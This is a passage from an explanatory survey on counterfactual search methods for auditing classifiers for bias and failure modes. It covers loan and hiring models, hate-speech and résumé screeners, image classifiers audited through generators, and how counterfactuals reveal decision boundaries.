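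For the applicant at (1, 1.5), two starting candidates might be (0.2, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.3). The lender would reject both, and their distances from the applicant are 1.36 and 1.20. Swapping their incomes produces (0.9, 0.4), at a distance of 1.10. A mutation that raises the income to 0.55 reduces the distance to 0.96. If a mutation raises it to 0.7 instead, the algorithm discards the candidate because the lender would approve that applicant. Over many generations, the best candidate should approach the true minimum of 0.8.

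In a later version of the paper, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their search isn't guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual, and they argue that no practical method can guarantee this for arbitrary black-box models. The distance it reports is therefore an upper limit on the smallest possible distance. On the Adult dataset of US census records, they used 1,000 candidates and 500 generations, which could mean half a million queries for one person. A developer can run that many, but an outside auditor probably can't if the system limits or charges for queries.

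The user can fix some features and set ranges for others. Without such limits, CERTIFAI suggested that one person at risk of diabetes lower their body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which isn't feasible. With limits, it suggested lowering glucose from 115 to 71. For another person, the search without limits changed the prediction by raising their age from 34 to 44. Sharma and colleagues rightly treat this as useless advice, but an auditor should still want to see it, because the risk of diabetes generally rises with age and a model that predicts a lower risk at 44 than at 34 may have learned something false.

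They also turn the distances into two scores. The robustness score is the average distance from an input to its counterfactual, so a higher score should mean that the classifier is harder to fool. On 5,000 photographs, the image model Inception-v3 scored highest at 1.17, followed by MobileNet at 1.08 and ResNet-50 at 1.06. An existing score that requires gradients gave the same order. For tables, they divide the average by the typical distance between two members of the same class. On the diabetes data, a decision tree scored 0.074, a support vector machine 0.387 and a neural network 0.486.

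I would be careful with these rankings.

A classifier can score well only because the genetic algorithm is worse at finding its nearby counterfactuals. An average can also hide a group of people who are very close to the decision boundary. The neural network's reported test accuracy of 98.6% on the diabetes data is far above the roughly 80% that other researchers usually get, so the test itself may be flawed.

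The fairness score, "burden", is the same average calculated for one group's unfavorable outcomes. On the census data, burden was higher for Black people and for those recorded as "Other" than for the remaining racial groups, so people in these two groups would typically have needed larger changes to get a favorable prediction. That could be due to race or to differences in education and hours worked, and burden doesn't separate the two. A second test separates them better by running the search twice for the same person, first with race fixed and then with race free to change. For one person, letting race change reduced the distance from about 1.59 to 1.15, which suggests that race affected the prediction. For another person, it made no difference.

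Auditors can now run this kind of search with ready-made tools. Microsoft's *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if* describes a dashboard that offers random search, a genetic algorithm, and a lookup that returns the nearest training record with the desired output. Because that record is real, it describes a possible person, but it may be far from the original, and showing it to an outsider could breach someone's privacy.

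### One fixed change for every hiring decision

An auditor who already suspects certain features can skip the search. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, divides a candidate's features into merits, such as education, and protected proxies, meaning protected attributes and close stand-ins for them. The audit sets the proxies to the values of the privileged group, leaves the merits alone and scores the candidate again:

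Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x₀)

Here x₀ is the altered candidate. A negative Δ means the proxies lowered the score. The audit flags a decision if the scores of x and x₀ fall on opposite sides of the hiring threshold. It takes two queries per decision, and every flag comes with a concrete counterfactual.

Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system, so he trained a classifier on the Adult census data and treated an income above $50,000 as "advance to the next round". In one case, a rejected candidate's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the change, enough to advance. An accompanying explanation, based on a simpler linear model, attributes 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race. These add up to only about 21.5 points of the 38-point increase, so the explanation is much less reliable than the flag.

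The audit flagged 8.0% of all decisions, but only 0.90% were rejections that would have become advances at the baseline. The other 7.1% were candidates who advanced but would have been rejected at the baseline. That is odd if the baseline is really privileged. It suggests that at least one attribute raised the scores of the group labelled disadvantaged. Age is a likely explanation because people over forty tend to earn more in these data.

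Barach reports that the size of Δ identifies flagged decisions with an area under the curve of 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is partly circular, because Δ also defines the flags. He also finds that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would catch 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% if reviewers picked people by group. But the two queries already identify every candidate he defines as harmed, so a reviewer could read only the flagged rejections, which make up 0.90% of decisions.

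More seriously, the audit misses proxies it was not given. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features labelled as merit, such as working hours, that are correlated with sex. Much of what the audit can find therefore depends on the choice of proxies.

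### Why text is harder

A language classifier converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. The auditor can calculate a gradient for those numbers, but following it usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word. At best, the auditor can use the gradient to choose which real words to try.

Trying every combination of word replacements soon becomes impractical. If a comment has 20 words and each has 10 plausible replacements, there are 200 ways to change one word, 19,000 ways to change two, and 1.14 million ways to change three. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of distance, because adding the single word "not" can reverse the correct answer and a complete paraphrase can leave it unchanged.

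The simplest approach is to remove words. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) applies it to prompts for text generators, masking words until a classifier labels no more than 5 of 100 generated continuations as toxic. One prompt about a suspended Florida teacher produced 24 toxic continuations out of 100. Masking "forcing" reduced this to 1, which seems reasonable. But masking "for" reduced it to 0, so a small edit can change the output without giving a meaningful explanation.

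### Swapping groups and names

An auditor who wants to vary only one thing can try every option. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test of hate speech classifiers. Each template has a gap for the name of a group, and the correct label is the same whichever of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or immigrants, fills it. They tested four large language models, all with a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full test.

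Changing the group changed Hy4 Preview's verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates, DeepSeek Flash's on 6.2%, and the other two models' on 2.2% and 0.9%. Wang and Song then compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six on the same templates. Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classed a sentence expressing disdain for "these women" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its stated reasons showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates it missed for women, although those reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdicts.

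When the models were given HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither drop was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 became worse at recognizing hate against immigrants.

The paired comparison can also show that part of an apparent bias comes from differences between the test sentences for each group. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. On identical templates, the excess was only 3.6 points. Most of the false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Overreacting to reclaimed slurs is still a fault, but it differs from treating the same sentence differently depending on the group it names.

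Researchers test résumé screeners in much the same way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses real job postings and pairs fictitious candidates who differ only in name, and *Bias in the Tails* (2026) draws on 320 first names across eight combinations of race and gender. Using many names helps because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class. The auditor also needs a baseline for how much the output varies for unrelated reasons, and could get one by swapping the order of the candidates or submitting the same résumé twice. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and order preferences were comparable in size to the demographic effects.

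### Letting a language model make the edit

Some changes require editing more than a name. To make a candidate older, for example, the auditor may have to alter dates and job titles throughout a résumé. A language model can make these edits quickly, but it may also change other details.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, try to prevent this by working in two stages. A language model first writes résumés with no demographic information, some suited to the job and some not. It then adds demographic signals to each one, with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. Including unsuitable candidates is useful because a biased system may also promote people it should reject. In a demonstration with 100 base candidates and five jobs, the changes in score stayed within the tolerances, but measures of rank stability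 and ranking quality gave some borderline results, including one for the neutral résumés.

Their check on the edits is weaker. To see whether the qualifications have drifted, they measure how far the edited résumé's score moves under the same ranking system they are auditing. A large movement could mean that the edit damaged the qualifications or that the system is biased, and the check can't separate the two. The nine demographic variants also change two to four attributes at once, so a bad result wouldn't show which attribute was responsible.

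A separate judge is a better safeguard. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editor must change only the target feature, even if the original phrasing is awkward, and may declare an edit impossible. A second model judges each rewrite. Another model corrects a failed rewrite once, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. Changing little can conflict with sounding natural. One prompt in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lets the model alter other words so that a sentence still makes sense after the group changes, as long as the sentence stays equally toxic.

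### UNMASK

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also automates the earlier step of deciding what to edit. It looks for shortcuts, which are surface patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no logical connection to it. In its main task, a classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier might learn to answer "contradicts" whenever the hypothesis contains "never".

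The language model GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. For the sentence-pair task, it proposed 625 patterns. The program removes duplicates and faulty code, then keeps the patterns that are associated with a label both in one part of the data and in a second part held back for checking. It selects the ten best and removes any that don't seem to influence the classifier on real examples.

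GPT-4o then creates counterfactuals by rewriting inputs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The line of code checks that the pattern has gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, works out the label without being given the correct one. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again using the feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls. They conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if the average fall exceeds three percentage points and is statistically significant.

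Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older and fairly small language classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing the overlap in words between the two sentences lowered the probability of "supports" by about 15 points. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed the test on both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data needn't affect the model. However, the probability fell by 7.4 points on average, more than for some patterns that passed, and they had only 27 distinct examples. They estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

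On a second task, detecting toxic comments, both classifiers used all ten patterns. Six of these involved words for race, religion or sexual orientation, which the program had found without any demographic labels. Removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 52 points. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67 points, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so relying on them isn't clearly a defect. The program tends to remove several patterns in one edit, so these figures may overstate the effect of each pattern. On film reviews, where words like "terrible" are legitimate evidence, the program found no shortcuts in use.

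The same lines of code can also help repair a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to divide the toxicity training data into balanced groups, then retrained BERT's final layer. The model's accuracy on the group it classified worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers got with groups labelled by hand.

The edits are good but imperfect. One published example removes "neither" and "no one" from a hypothesis about temples in Nepal and adds "cannot" and "unknown". The code accepts this because its list of negative words includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT reacts to negation in general, an edit like that will understate the effect of negation. The prompt also permits changes larger than the minimum if a pattern is hard to remove, so the result is a small harmful change but not necessarily the smallest.

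A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 edits that the automatic judge had accepted. Of these, 98 removed the pattern and 94 preserved the correct label (45 of 50 on sentence pairs and 49 of 50 on toxic comments). The five sentence-pair edits that failed to preserve the label were borderline, such as softening "never" to "rarely". With one reviewer and 100 edits, the true rate of label preservation could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 97%.

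That is probably good enough for UNMASK, which averages over many edits to test whether a classifier relies on a pattern. A worst-case audit is more sensitive to bad edits because it selects the edits that change the output, and these are likely to include edits that change the meaning. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 edits and 60 of them alter the correct label. If a good classifier changes its answer on 50 of those 60 and on 25 of the other 940, the audit will report 75 failures, including 50 where the classifier was right to change its answer.

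## Finding harmful changes in images

An image classifier's inputs are numbers, so an auditor can follow its gradient directly, which she couldn't do with words. But the smallest change that alters the output is usually invisible.

### Why pixel searches find noise

A color photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies half of them by a weight of 0.01 and the other half by a weight of −0.01, then adds up the results. An auditor changes every value by one step, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The picture looks the same, but its score rises by 1,966. Random noise of the same strength, such as noise from a camera sensor, would typically change the score by about 4, because most of the steps cancel out. Brightening the whole picture by one step wouldn't change the score.

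A visible change may raise the score less than the noise does. Brightening a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 50 steps raises the score by at most 600. The patch is also the larger change, with a straight-line distance from the original image of 1,732, compared with 443 for the noise, so a search for the smallest harmful change would return the noise.

Real image classifiers are more complicated, but following their gradients tends to produce the same result. Goldwasser and Hooker don't think a more sophisticated penalty on the size of the change would help. For example, a penalty on the number of altered pixels would rule out a change in lighting, which alters nearly every pixel.

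A security engineer should still want to see the noise, because an attacker could add it to a file. A clinic would learn very little from it about how the classifier handles dim rooms or cheap cameras, since neither would produce that exact pattern. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* makes the same point about biometric logins. Tests with invisible changes measure resistance to a deliberate attack, but the developer also needs to know which ordinary faces would fool the system by accident.

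### Searching through a generator

The auditor can look for visible changes by limiting the search to pictures that a generator can produce. A generator is a neural network trained on many examples to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. StyleGAN, a popular generator for faces, can work with codes of only 512 numbers. Changing the code might lengthen someone's hair or darken the background, but it is unlikely to produce the finely tuned noise that results from searching over individual pixels.

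The auditor first looks for a code z whose picture, G(z), closely matches the original photograph x. She then changes the code slightly, generates the new picture and submits it to the classifier. If the result is better by the chosen objective, she continues from the new code. If she has access to the classifier's internals, she can calculate a gradient through both networks to decide how to change the code. Without that access, she can use an evolutionary search like CERTIFAI's.

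The objective adds a third term to the penalty search:

maximize h(x′, f(x′)) − λ·d(x, x′) − μ·u(x′), where x′ = G(z′)

As before, h is the harm and d is the size of the change. The new term, u, measures how unrealistic the picture is, and μ is the weight the auditor gives it. She needs this term because extreme codes can produce distorted pictures. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The auditor can calculate u from the discriminator's score.

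The generator seldom reproduces the original photograph exactly, so the auditor should classify the reconstruction before editing it. If the classifier's output already differs from its output for the original photograph, the generator caused the change.

### The first audits of this kind

*Plausible Counterfactuals* (Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser, 2020) audited a classifier that labels faces as male or female. A GAN edited the faces by adjusting 13 attributes, such as hair color, glasses and age. The search used only the classifier's output scores. It treated harm, size and realism as separate goals and returned the Pareto-optimal edits, so it didn't require choosing λ or μ.

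The search repeatedly made men's hair blonde to change the output from "male" to "female", and darkened women's hair to do the reverse. The training data, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, contained more blonde women than blonde men. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser removed the blonde women, trained the classifier again and repeated the search. This time the output for a man changed even when his hair wasn't blonde, and the edits to a woman's face relied more on other features, such as her age. Hair color still seemed to have some influence. Removing the suspected cause is a good way to test an explanation, but they show the result for only two faces.

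One of the 13 attributes is gender, and the published objective does not prevent the search from changing it. If an edit makes a man look like a woman, a good classifier should change its answer. The auditor would have to exclude such edits or check for them afterwards.

*Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, a later paper with three additional authors, extended the method to six classifiers. For each classifier, the researchers tried 5,000 edits to one randomly chosen photograph or object.

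| Classifier | Accuracy | What the edits mainly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe or other footwear | 94% | Color, but not shape |
| Male or female face | 98% | Blonde hair, glasses, a smile |
| 1,000 types of object | 75% | Color, from a crab towards pyjamas |
| Chair or Xbox, in three dimensions | 96% | A denser middle |
| Cathedral or office | 98% | A whiter background |
| Handwritten digits | 96% | Missing strokes |

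Some of these results suggest gaps or biases in the training data. None of the cathedral photographs had a completely overcast sky, which may be why whitening the background could mislead the classifier. In the face data, glasses are more common on men, but the combination of glasses, blonde hair and a smile is more common on women. The search found that combination. The crab image was harder to change, as no edit both looked clearly realistic and got a high "pyjamas" score. The experiments used only one starting input per classifier, so they show that such failures are possible but can't measure how often they occur.

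The digit experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and started from a 4. Most of the edited digits had incomplete shapes, and the classifier seemed to confuse 4s with 8s. MNIST consists mostly of properly written digits, so the classifier had been trained on few broken ones. The researchers then added an eleventh class, made up of digits with a part erased, and ran the search again. There were now fewer ways to mislead the classifier by erasing strokes, and the search returned shapes that didn't look like digits.

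The method still rated those shapes as plausible because the extended data included fragments. Its realism score measures how closely an image resembles the generator's training data, so a person may disagree with it.

### Deciding what to change

A fixed set of attributes limits the audit to features that somebody has already labelled. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets the auditor type in her own attributes. Its system, ZOOM, uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP encodes "a face with eyeglasses" and "a face", and ZOOM uses the difference between the two encodings to find a direction in which to move StyleGAN's code. ZOOM then follows the classifier's gradient to set how far it moves in each direction.

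ZOOM's objective also penalizes edits that change the correct answer, as judged by CLIP. In an audit of a classifier that detects eyeglasses, the penalty makes the search less likely to simply add or remove the glasses. To keep images realistic, ZOOM relies on StyleGAN, a penalty for departing from the original picture's structure, and a limit on how far each attribute can move, without a separate realism score. In a study with 34 participants, they agreed that edited images kept their original label in 91% to 94% of answers for faces and 88% to 90% for animals. Participants recognized edited faces as artificial 62% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but did little better than guessing for animals.

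Luo and colleagues tested whether ZOOM could find a fault they had deliberately introduced. They trained an age classifier on images of 10,000 young people with bangs, 10,000 older people without them, and only 100 people for each of the other two combinations. ZOOM correctly ranked bangs as the attribute with the most influence.

With five attributes to edit, ZOOM changed an age classifier's output on 62% of faces, and adding beards, smiles and lipstick raised this to 91%. For a classifier of "big lips", adding beards and smiles raised the rate from 83% to 96%, but then adding lipstick lowered it to 94%. A perfect search would never do worse on the same faces with more options, so this drop must come from the search or from the sample. In a separate comparison, a different rule for updating the edits lowered the age classifier's rate from 67% to 50% but kept the pictures closer to the originals.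 These rates therefore depend on the search as well as on the classifier.

Training the age classifier on ZOOM's pictures raised the share of edits it withstood in a 25-step search from 20% to 97%, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The test used the same kind of edits as the training, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would withstand changes to attributes that nobody had specified.

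An auditor may well fail to think of the attribute that matters. *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes UMO, a system that doesn't require the auditor to suggest any. UMO first searches for edits that change the classifier's output across many pictures, then uses CLIP to match those edits to a list of attributes written by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues tested it on three classifiers in which they had planted biases. UMO ranked the planted attribute first in two of them (smiling in one, lipstick in the other). In the third, an age classifier biased towards bangs, it ranked bangs second, after brown hair. Wang and colleagues regard brown hair as a real bias too, because 86% of the brown-haired people in the data have the label "young". The strength of that evidence depends on the share of people without brown hair who have the same label.

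UMO also uses CLIP to check that the correct answer hasn't changed. When Wang and colleagues removed this check in an audit of a gender classifier, the search simply changed the person's apparent gender. But the check makes CLIP a reference model, so the search will tend to miss any mistake that CLIP and the classifier share.

Another approach is to edit a description of the picture. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues) uses one model to caption a photograph and a second to change one thing in the caption, such as the breed of dog pulling a sled. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, then edits the photograph to match. LANCE filters out captions that alter the object the classifier is supposed to recognize. The classifier has no influence on which edits LANCE makes, so the method isn't a worst-case search and is more like swapping names on a résumé.

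Prabhu and colleagues edited photographs from 15 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and tested four classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell by between 4.2 and 8.0 percentage points. When the generator reconstructed the photographs without edits, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points, so reconstruction wasn't causing the fall. They also grouped similar edits to find specific weaknesses. For the classifier ResNet-50, changing the background color moved its confidence in "howler monkey" by an average of 40 points, and replacing a car with a bus moved its confidence in "seat belt" by 31.

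Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. The other 5% could account for most of the 5.8-point drop in ResNet-50's accuracy. The model classified about 80% of the original photographs correctly, so if it was marked wrong on every picture whose label no longer applied, that alone would lower its accuracy by about 4 points.

### Letting the classifier guide the generator

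*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) also uses Stable Diffusion, but lets the classifier guide it. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step, using a text prompt as guidance. If the steps involve no randomness, the starting noise and the guidance determine the picture. A program can then calculate how to adjust them to increase any score that has a gradient. This allows DiG-IN to find pictures that an auditor wouldn't have known how to describe in a prompt.

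One such score is the disagreement between two classifiers, one of which serves as a reference model. Augustin and colleagues compared CLIP, which can classify pictures by matching them to class names, with ConvNeXt, a classifier trained on ImageNet. DiG-IN produced waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges that it labelled "steel arch bridge", and spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon". CLIP appears to respond to the separate words in a class name, even when the object is something else.

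They then looked for similar photographs in a large collection of web images, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. It also mislabelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges. This is much better evidence than generated pictures alone, because it shows that the search found errors CLIP also makes on real photographs.

DiG-IN can also edit a photograph until the classifier assigns it to a chosen class. In a user study, people rated 76% of these edits as realistic, compared with 40% for an earlier method. But the edits usually add features of the new class, and a classifier should change its prediction when a dog is given the features of a fox. An auditor looking for failures would do better to search for images on which classifiers disagree.

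A simpler method, called Counterfactual Attacks, has neither a size term nor a realism term. Goldwasser and Hooker repeatedly apply

z ← z + η∇f(G(z))

where η is the size of each step and the gradient is taken with respect to the code z. They stop at the first picture whose score reaches the target. The generator should keep the picture realistic, and stopping early should keep the change fairly small, but the method guarantees neither. In return, there is no λ or μ to tune, and any picture it returns does reach the target, which a penalty search can't promise.

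Goldwasser and Hooker tried the method on MNIST with a code of 64 numbers. The classifier had mistaken a 6 for a 0, and the search gradually lengthened the stroke at the top left until the output changed to 6. Showing each step helps a viewer see which part of the digit mattered. The search also turned a 4 into a 9, which is a good explanation but not a failure, so an auditor would have to add a check on the correct answer. They didn't compare the method with a wide range of others because they were aiming for ease of use rather than the best pictures.

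They also suggest a way to summarize the results. If the data have labels for attributes such as smiling, the auditor can train a small model to predict each attribute, then measure how much its prediction changes between the original and the counterfactual. Averaging these changes over many pictures saves her from describing hundreds of edits by eye.

### Does the picture have to be realistic?

Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser restrict the search to pictures that could plausibly arise without a computer, because they want to find faults that users might encounter. Kelly and colleagues object to using a generator for the search, because the generator is itself a black box. When a generated picture changes the classifier's output, the auditor can't easily tell whether she has learned about the classifier's decision boundary or about what the generator tends to produce. They also consider realism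 unnecessary for an audit and think it can hide what the classifier responds to.

Image generators can change attributes that an edit wasn't meant to change. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the generator also changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. When it changed "people" to "athletes", the generator changed their apparent race. An auditor might have blamed any resulting error on the occupation. Luo and colleagues tested the classifier with the planted bias using two generators. The test identified bangs with both, but StyleGAN made the classifier look more sensitive to other attributes, probably because its edits affect several attributes at once.

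Using more than one generator may reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues audited a cat-and-dog classifier with StyleGAN and again with a diffusion model, and the same six attributes ranked highest both times, including eye color and pupil shape. The two audits weren't completely independent, because both used CLIP to check the labels and name the attributes.

Kelly and colleagues work without a generator, starting from images that the classifier labels as diseased, such as brain scans with tumors. A program called ReX hides different parts of each image and queries the classifier to narrow the image down to a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label. In a stricter version, hiding those pixels must also remove the label.

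To alter a scan that the classifier considers healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased scan and looks up its important pixels. It places a small rectangle at the corresponding location on the healthy scan, then moves the brightness values inside it towards those of the important pixels. If the classifier's output doesn't change, the method moves them further, and eventually tries a larger rectangle. A clinician can choose the location instead. The method is deterministic and needs no gradients, and the auditor can trace the new brightness values to a particular scan.

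The test used 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. The stricter version of the method changed the label of 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25, on a scale designed to match how different two images look to people. It changed the label of 67% of the skin lesion photographs within a larger distance of 0.48. A GAN changed the label of most brain scans, but every edit, measured pixel by pixel, was larger than the difference between 99% of pairs of real scans. Its edited images were also far more alike than the originals. It seems to have learned to turn almost any scan into much the same picture, from which an auditor would learn very little about the classifier.

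The comparison favors methods that make small changes, as the new method is designed to do. When Kelly and colleagues allowed larger changes to the skin photographs, the GAN and a diffusion model succeeded more often. They didn't test ZOOM, UMO or DiG-IN, which all use the classifier's gradient and can penalize large changes. The new method also relies on an outside collection of diseased images, so it can't imitate a type of tumor missing from that collection.

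Every test went from "healthy" to "diseased", which is a bigger limitation for an audit of missed cancers. The auditor needs the reverse, and it isn't obvious how to get it, since the method copies signs of disease and there may be no equivalent signs of health. The classifier had also got some of the negative images wrong. In one published example, a small edit made it report a tumor that was already there. That edit corrected an error, so an auditor shouldn't count it as a harmful change.

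### What the auditor can use in a refusal rule

A refusal rule has to pick out risky pictures as they arrive, so the auditor needs a finding she can turn into a test of ordinary pictures. If a white sky misleads the classifier, the system could measure the sky's brightness and refuse photographs where it exceeds some limit. Searches that name the attribute, such as ZOOM and UMO, make this easier. With DiG-IN, somebody has to look at the pictures and work out what they have in common.

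The named attribute may also not be the one that caused the failure. If the lifeguard pictures misled a classifier because the generator had changed the person's gender, a rule about lifeguards would refuse many harmless pictures and miss the real problem. Before writing the rule, the auditor should look at the edited pictures and try to reproduce the failure with a second generator.

Limiting the search to realistic pictures makes the findings more relevant to everyday use, but the audit then covers only conditions that the generator can reproduce. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their version of StyleGAN works poorly on pictures unlike its training data. If a clinic trains a generator on photographs from its old camera, the search may never show how the classifier performs on photographs from a new one. The auditor could partly fill this gap with simple changes that need no generator,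 such as blurring or darkening the photograph.

An auditor can test for almost nothing based on pixel noise, because ordinary photographs don't contain it. The method of Kelly and colleagues gives her a location and a set of brightness values, which may not correspond to anything a doctor would recognize. She could instead run the method on each new scan that the classifier labels "healthy", and reject those where a very small edit changes the label to "diseased". She wouldn't need a description of the fault, but she would need extra queries for every patient. Kelly and colleagues didn't examine whether the scans whose labels change most easily are the ones with missed tumors, so the idea needs testing first.

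The choice of method also depends on the auditor's access to the classifier. ZOOM, UMO, DiG-IN and Counterfactual Attacks all need the classifier's gradients, which an outside auditor may not have. She could still use the method of Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser if the classifier returns its scores, or LANCE or the method of Kelly and colleagues if it returns only a label.

The digit experiment came closest to testing a refusal rule, because the label "broken digit" is in effect a refusal to classify the image as a particular digit. Adding that label made it harder to mislead the classifier by erasing strokes, but the search then found other shapes that misled it. An auditor who adds a refusal rule should therefore repeat the search on the whole system, including the rule.

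## What the counterfactuals show about the decision boundary

Suppose a search finds that the lender who approved the applicant at (1, 1.5) would reject her at (0.2, 1), with £4,000 in savings and an income of £20,000. The auditor now knows that moving from the first point to the second crosses the boundary, so the applicant is at most 0.94 away from it. To find the crossing, the auditor can submit the midpoint, keep the half whose endpoints get different decisions, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original length and lower the limit on the applicant's distance to 0.86. The limit stays above the true distance of 0.8 because the search moved in a slightly different direction from the shortest path to the boundary.

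A proof that no counterfactual is closer than 0.8 would be much more useful, because it would mean that the lender approves everyone within 0.8 of this applicant. Most search methods, including CERTIFAI, can't produce such a proof for a complicated model.

### One query for a linear classifier

With straight-line distance, the closest counterfactual for a linear classifier always changes each feature in proportion to its weight. This is why this applicant's changes of 0.48 and 0.64 were in the ratio 3:4.

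Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) use this fact in *XAudit* to test whether a classifier is sensitive to a feature, meaning that two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different outputs. A company keeps its model secret but answers each of the auditor's queries with a label and an explanation. In a linear classifier, every feature with a nonzero weight is sensitive, so the auditor asks for one closest counterfactual and checks whether the feature has changed. Yadav and colleagues prove that this single query is enough. If 1% of all pairs of inputs revealed a difference, an auditor who tried random pairs would need about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one that did.

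The proof depends on how the company measures distance. If it adds up the changes instead, the closest counterfactual for the same applicant lowers only her income, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that savings don't matter. The test also gives the same result for a weight of 0.001 as for a weight of 3, so the auditor should look at the size of the change as well.

Other kinds of explanation helped much less in the worst case. An anchor is a box around an input within which all or nearly all inputs get the same output. The worst anchors contain only points whose output the auditor could have worked out anyway, so she needs about as many queries as without them. For a decision tree, the company can reveal the path of yes-or-no questions that led to the decision, but the auditor may still need a number of queries proportional to the size of the tree.

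Results were better in typical cases, with ordinary anchors cutting the queries needed to estimate a linear classifier's weights by more than half on the Adult census data. For a tree of 1,158 nodes trained on the same data, the auditor needed 10 queries on average to find that the tree used gender, compared with 160 for random testing. On a credit-default tree of 1,030 nodes, the figures were 54 and 905. These experiments slightly overstate what an auditor can prove from a path, since a tree may split on gender and then give the same output on both branches.

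All of these results assume that the company is honest. Suppose the lender wants to hide its use of savings, so it claims that the closest counterfactual is (1, 0.5), which lowers only the applicant's income. The auditor can easily confirm that the lender would reject an applicant with these values, but checking that no counterfactual is closer is harder. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling points closer to the original than the one the lender returned and looking for one with a different output. Here about 5% of such points would expose the lie. With 20 features and the same distances, only about 2 in a million would. An auditor who runs her own search doesn't have to trust the company, but she usually loses the guarantee that the counterfactual is the closest.

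### When the boundary bends

Now suppose the lender ignores any savings above £20,000. An applicant with £40,000 in savings and an income of £20,000 is at (2, 1), and her closest counterfactual lowers her income by £10,000 and leaves her savings unchanged. An auditor who applied the single-query test to her would conclude that savings don't matter. The original applicant's closest counterfactual is the same as before and shows that savings do matter. The two results differ because each counterfactual is accurate only for its own part of the boundary.

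Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at right angles. Each counterfactual therefore shows which way the boundary faces, but only at the point where the line meets it. An auditor can collect many of these points and approximate the boundary by joining the flat pieces tangent to it at each one.

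How many she needs depends heavily on the number of features. For a smooth boundary around an approved region with no dents, Dissanayake and Dutta show that the share of inputs on which the approximation is wrong shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(−2/(d−1))

where n is the number of counterfactuals and d is the number of features. With two features, doubling the number of counterfactuals cuts the error to a quarter. With 20 features, it takes about 700 times as many to cut the error in half. A boundary with dents in it generally needs more still. An auditor with a few hundred counterfactuals from a 20-feature model has therefore seen a small part of its boundary, and the inputs she started from determined which part.

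### Several closest counterfactuals

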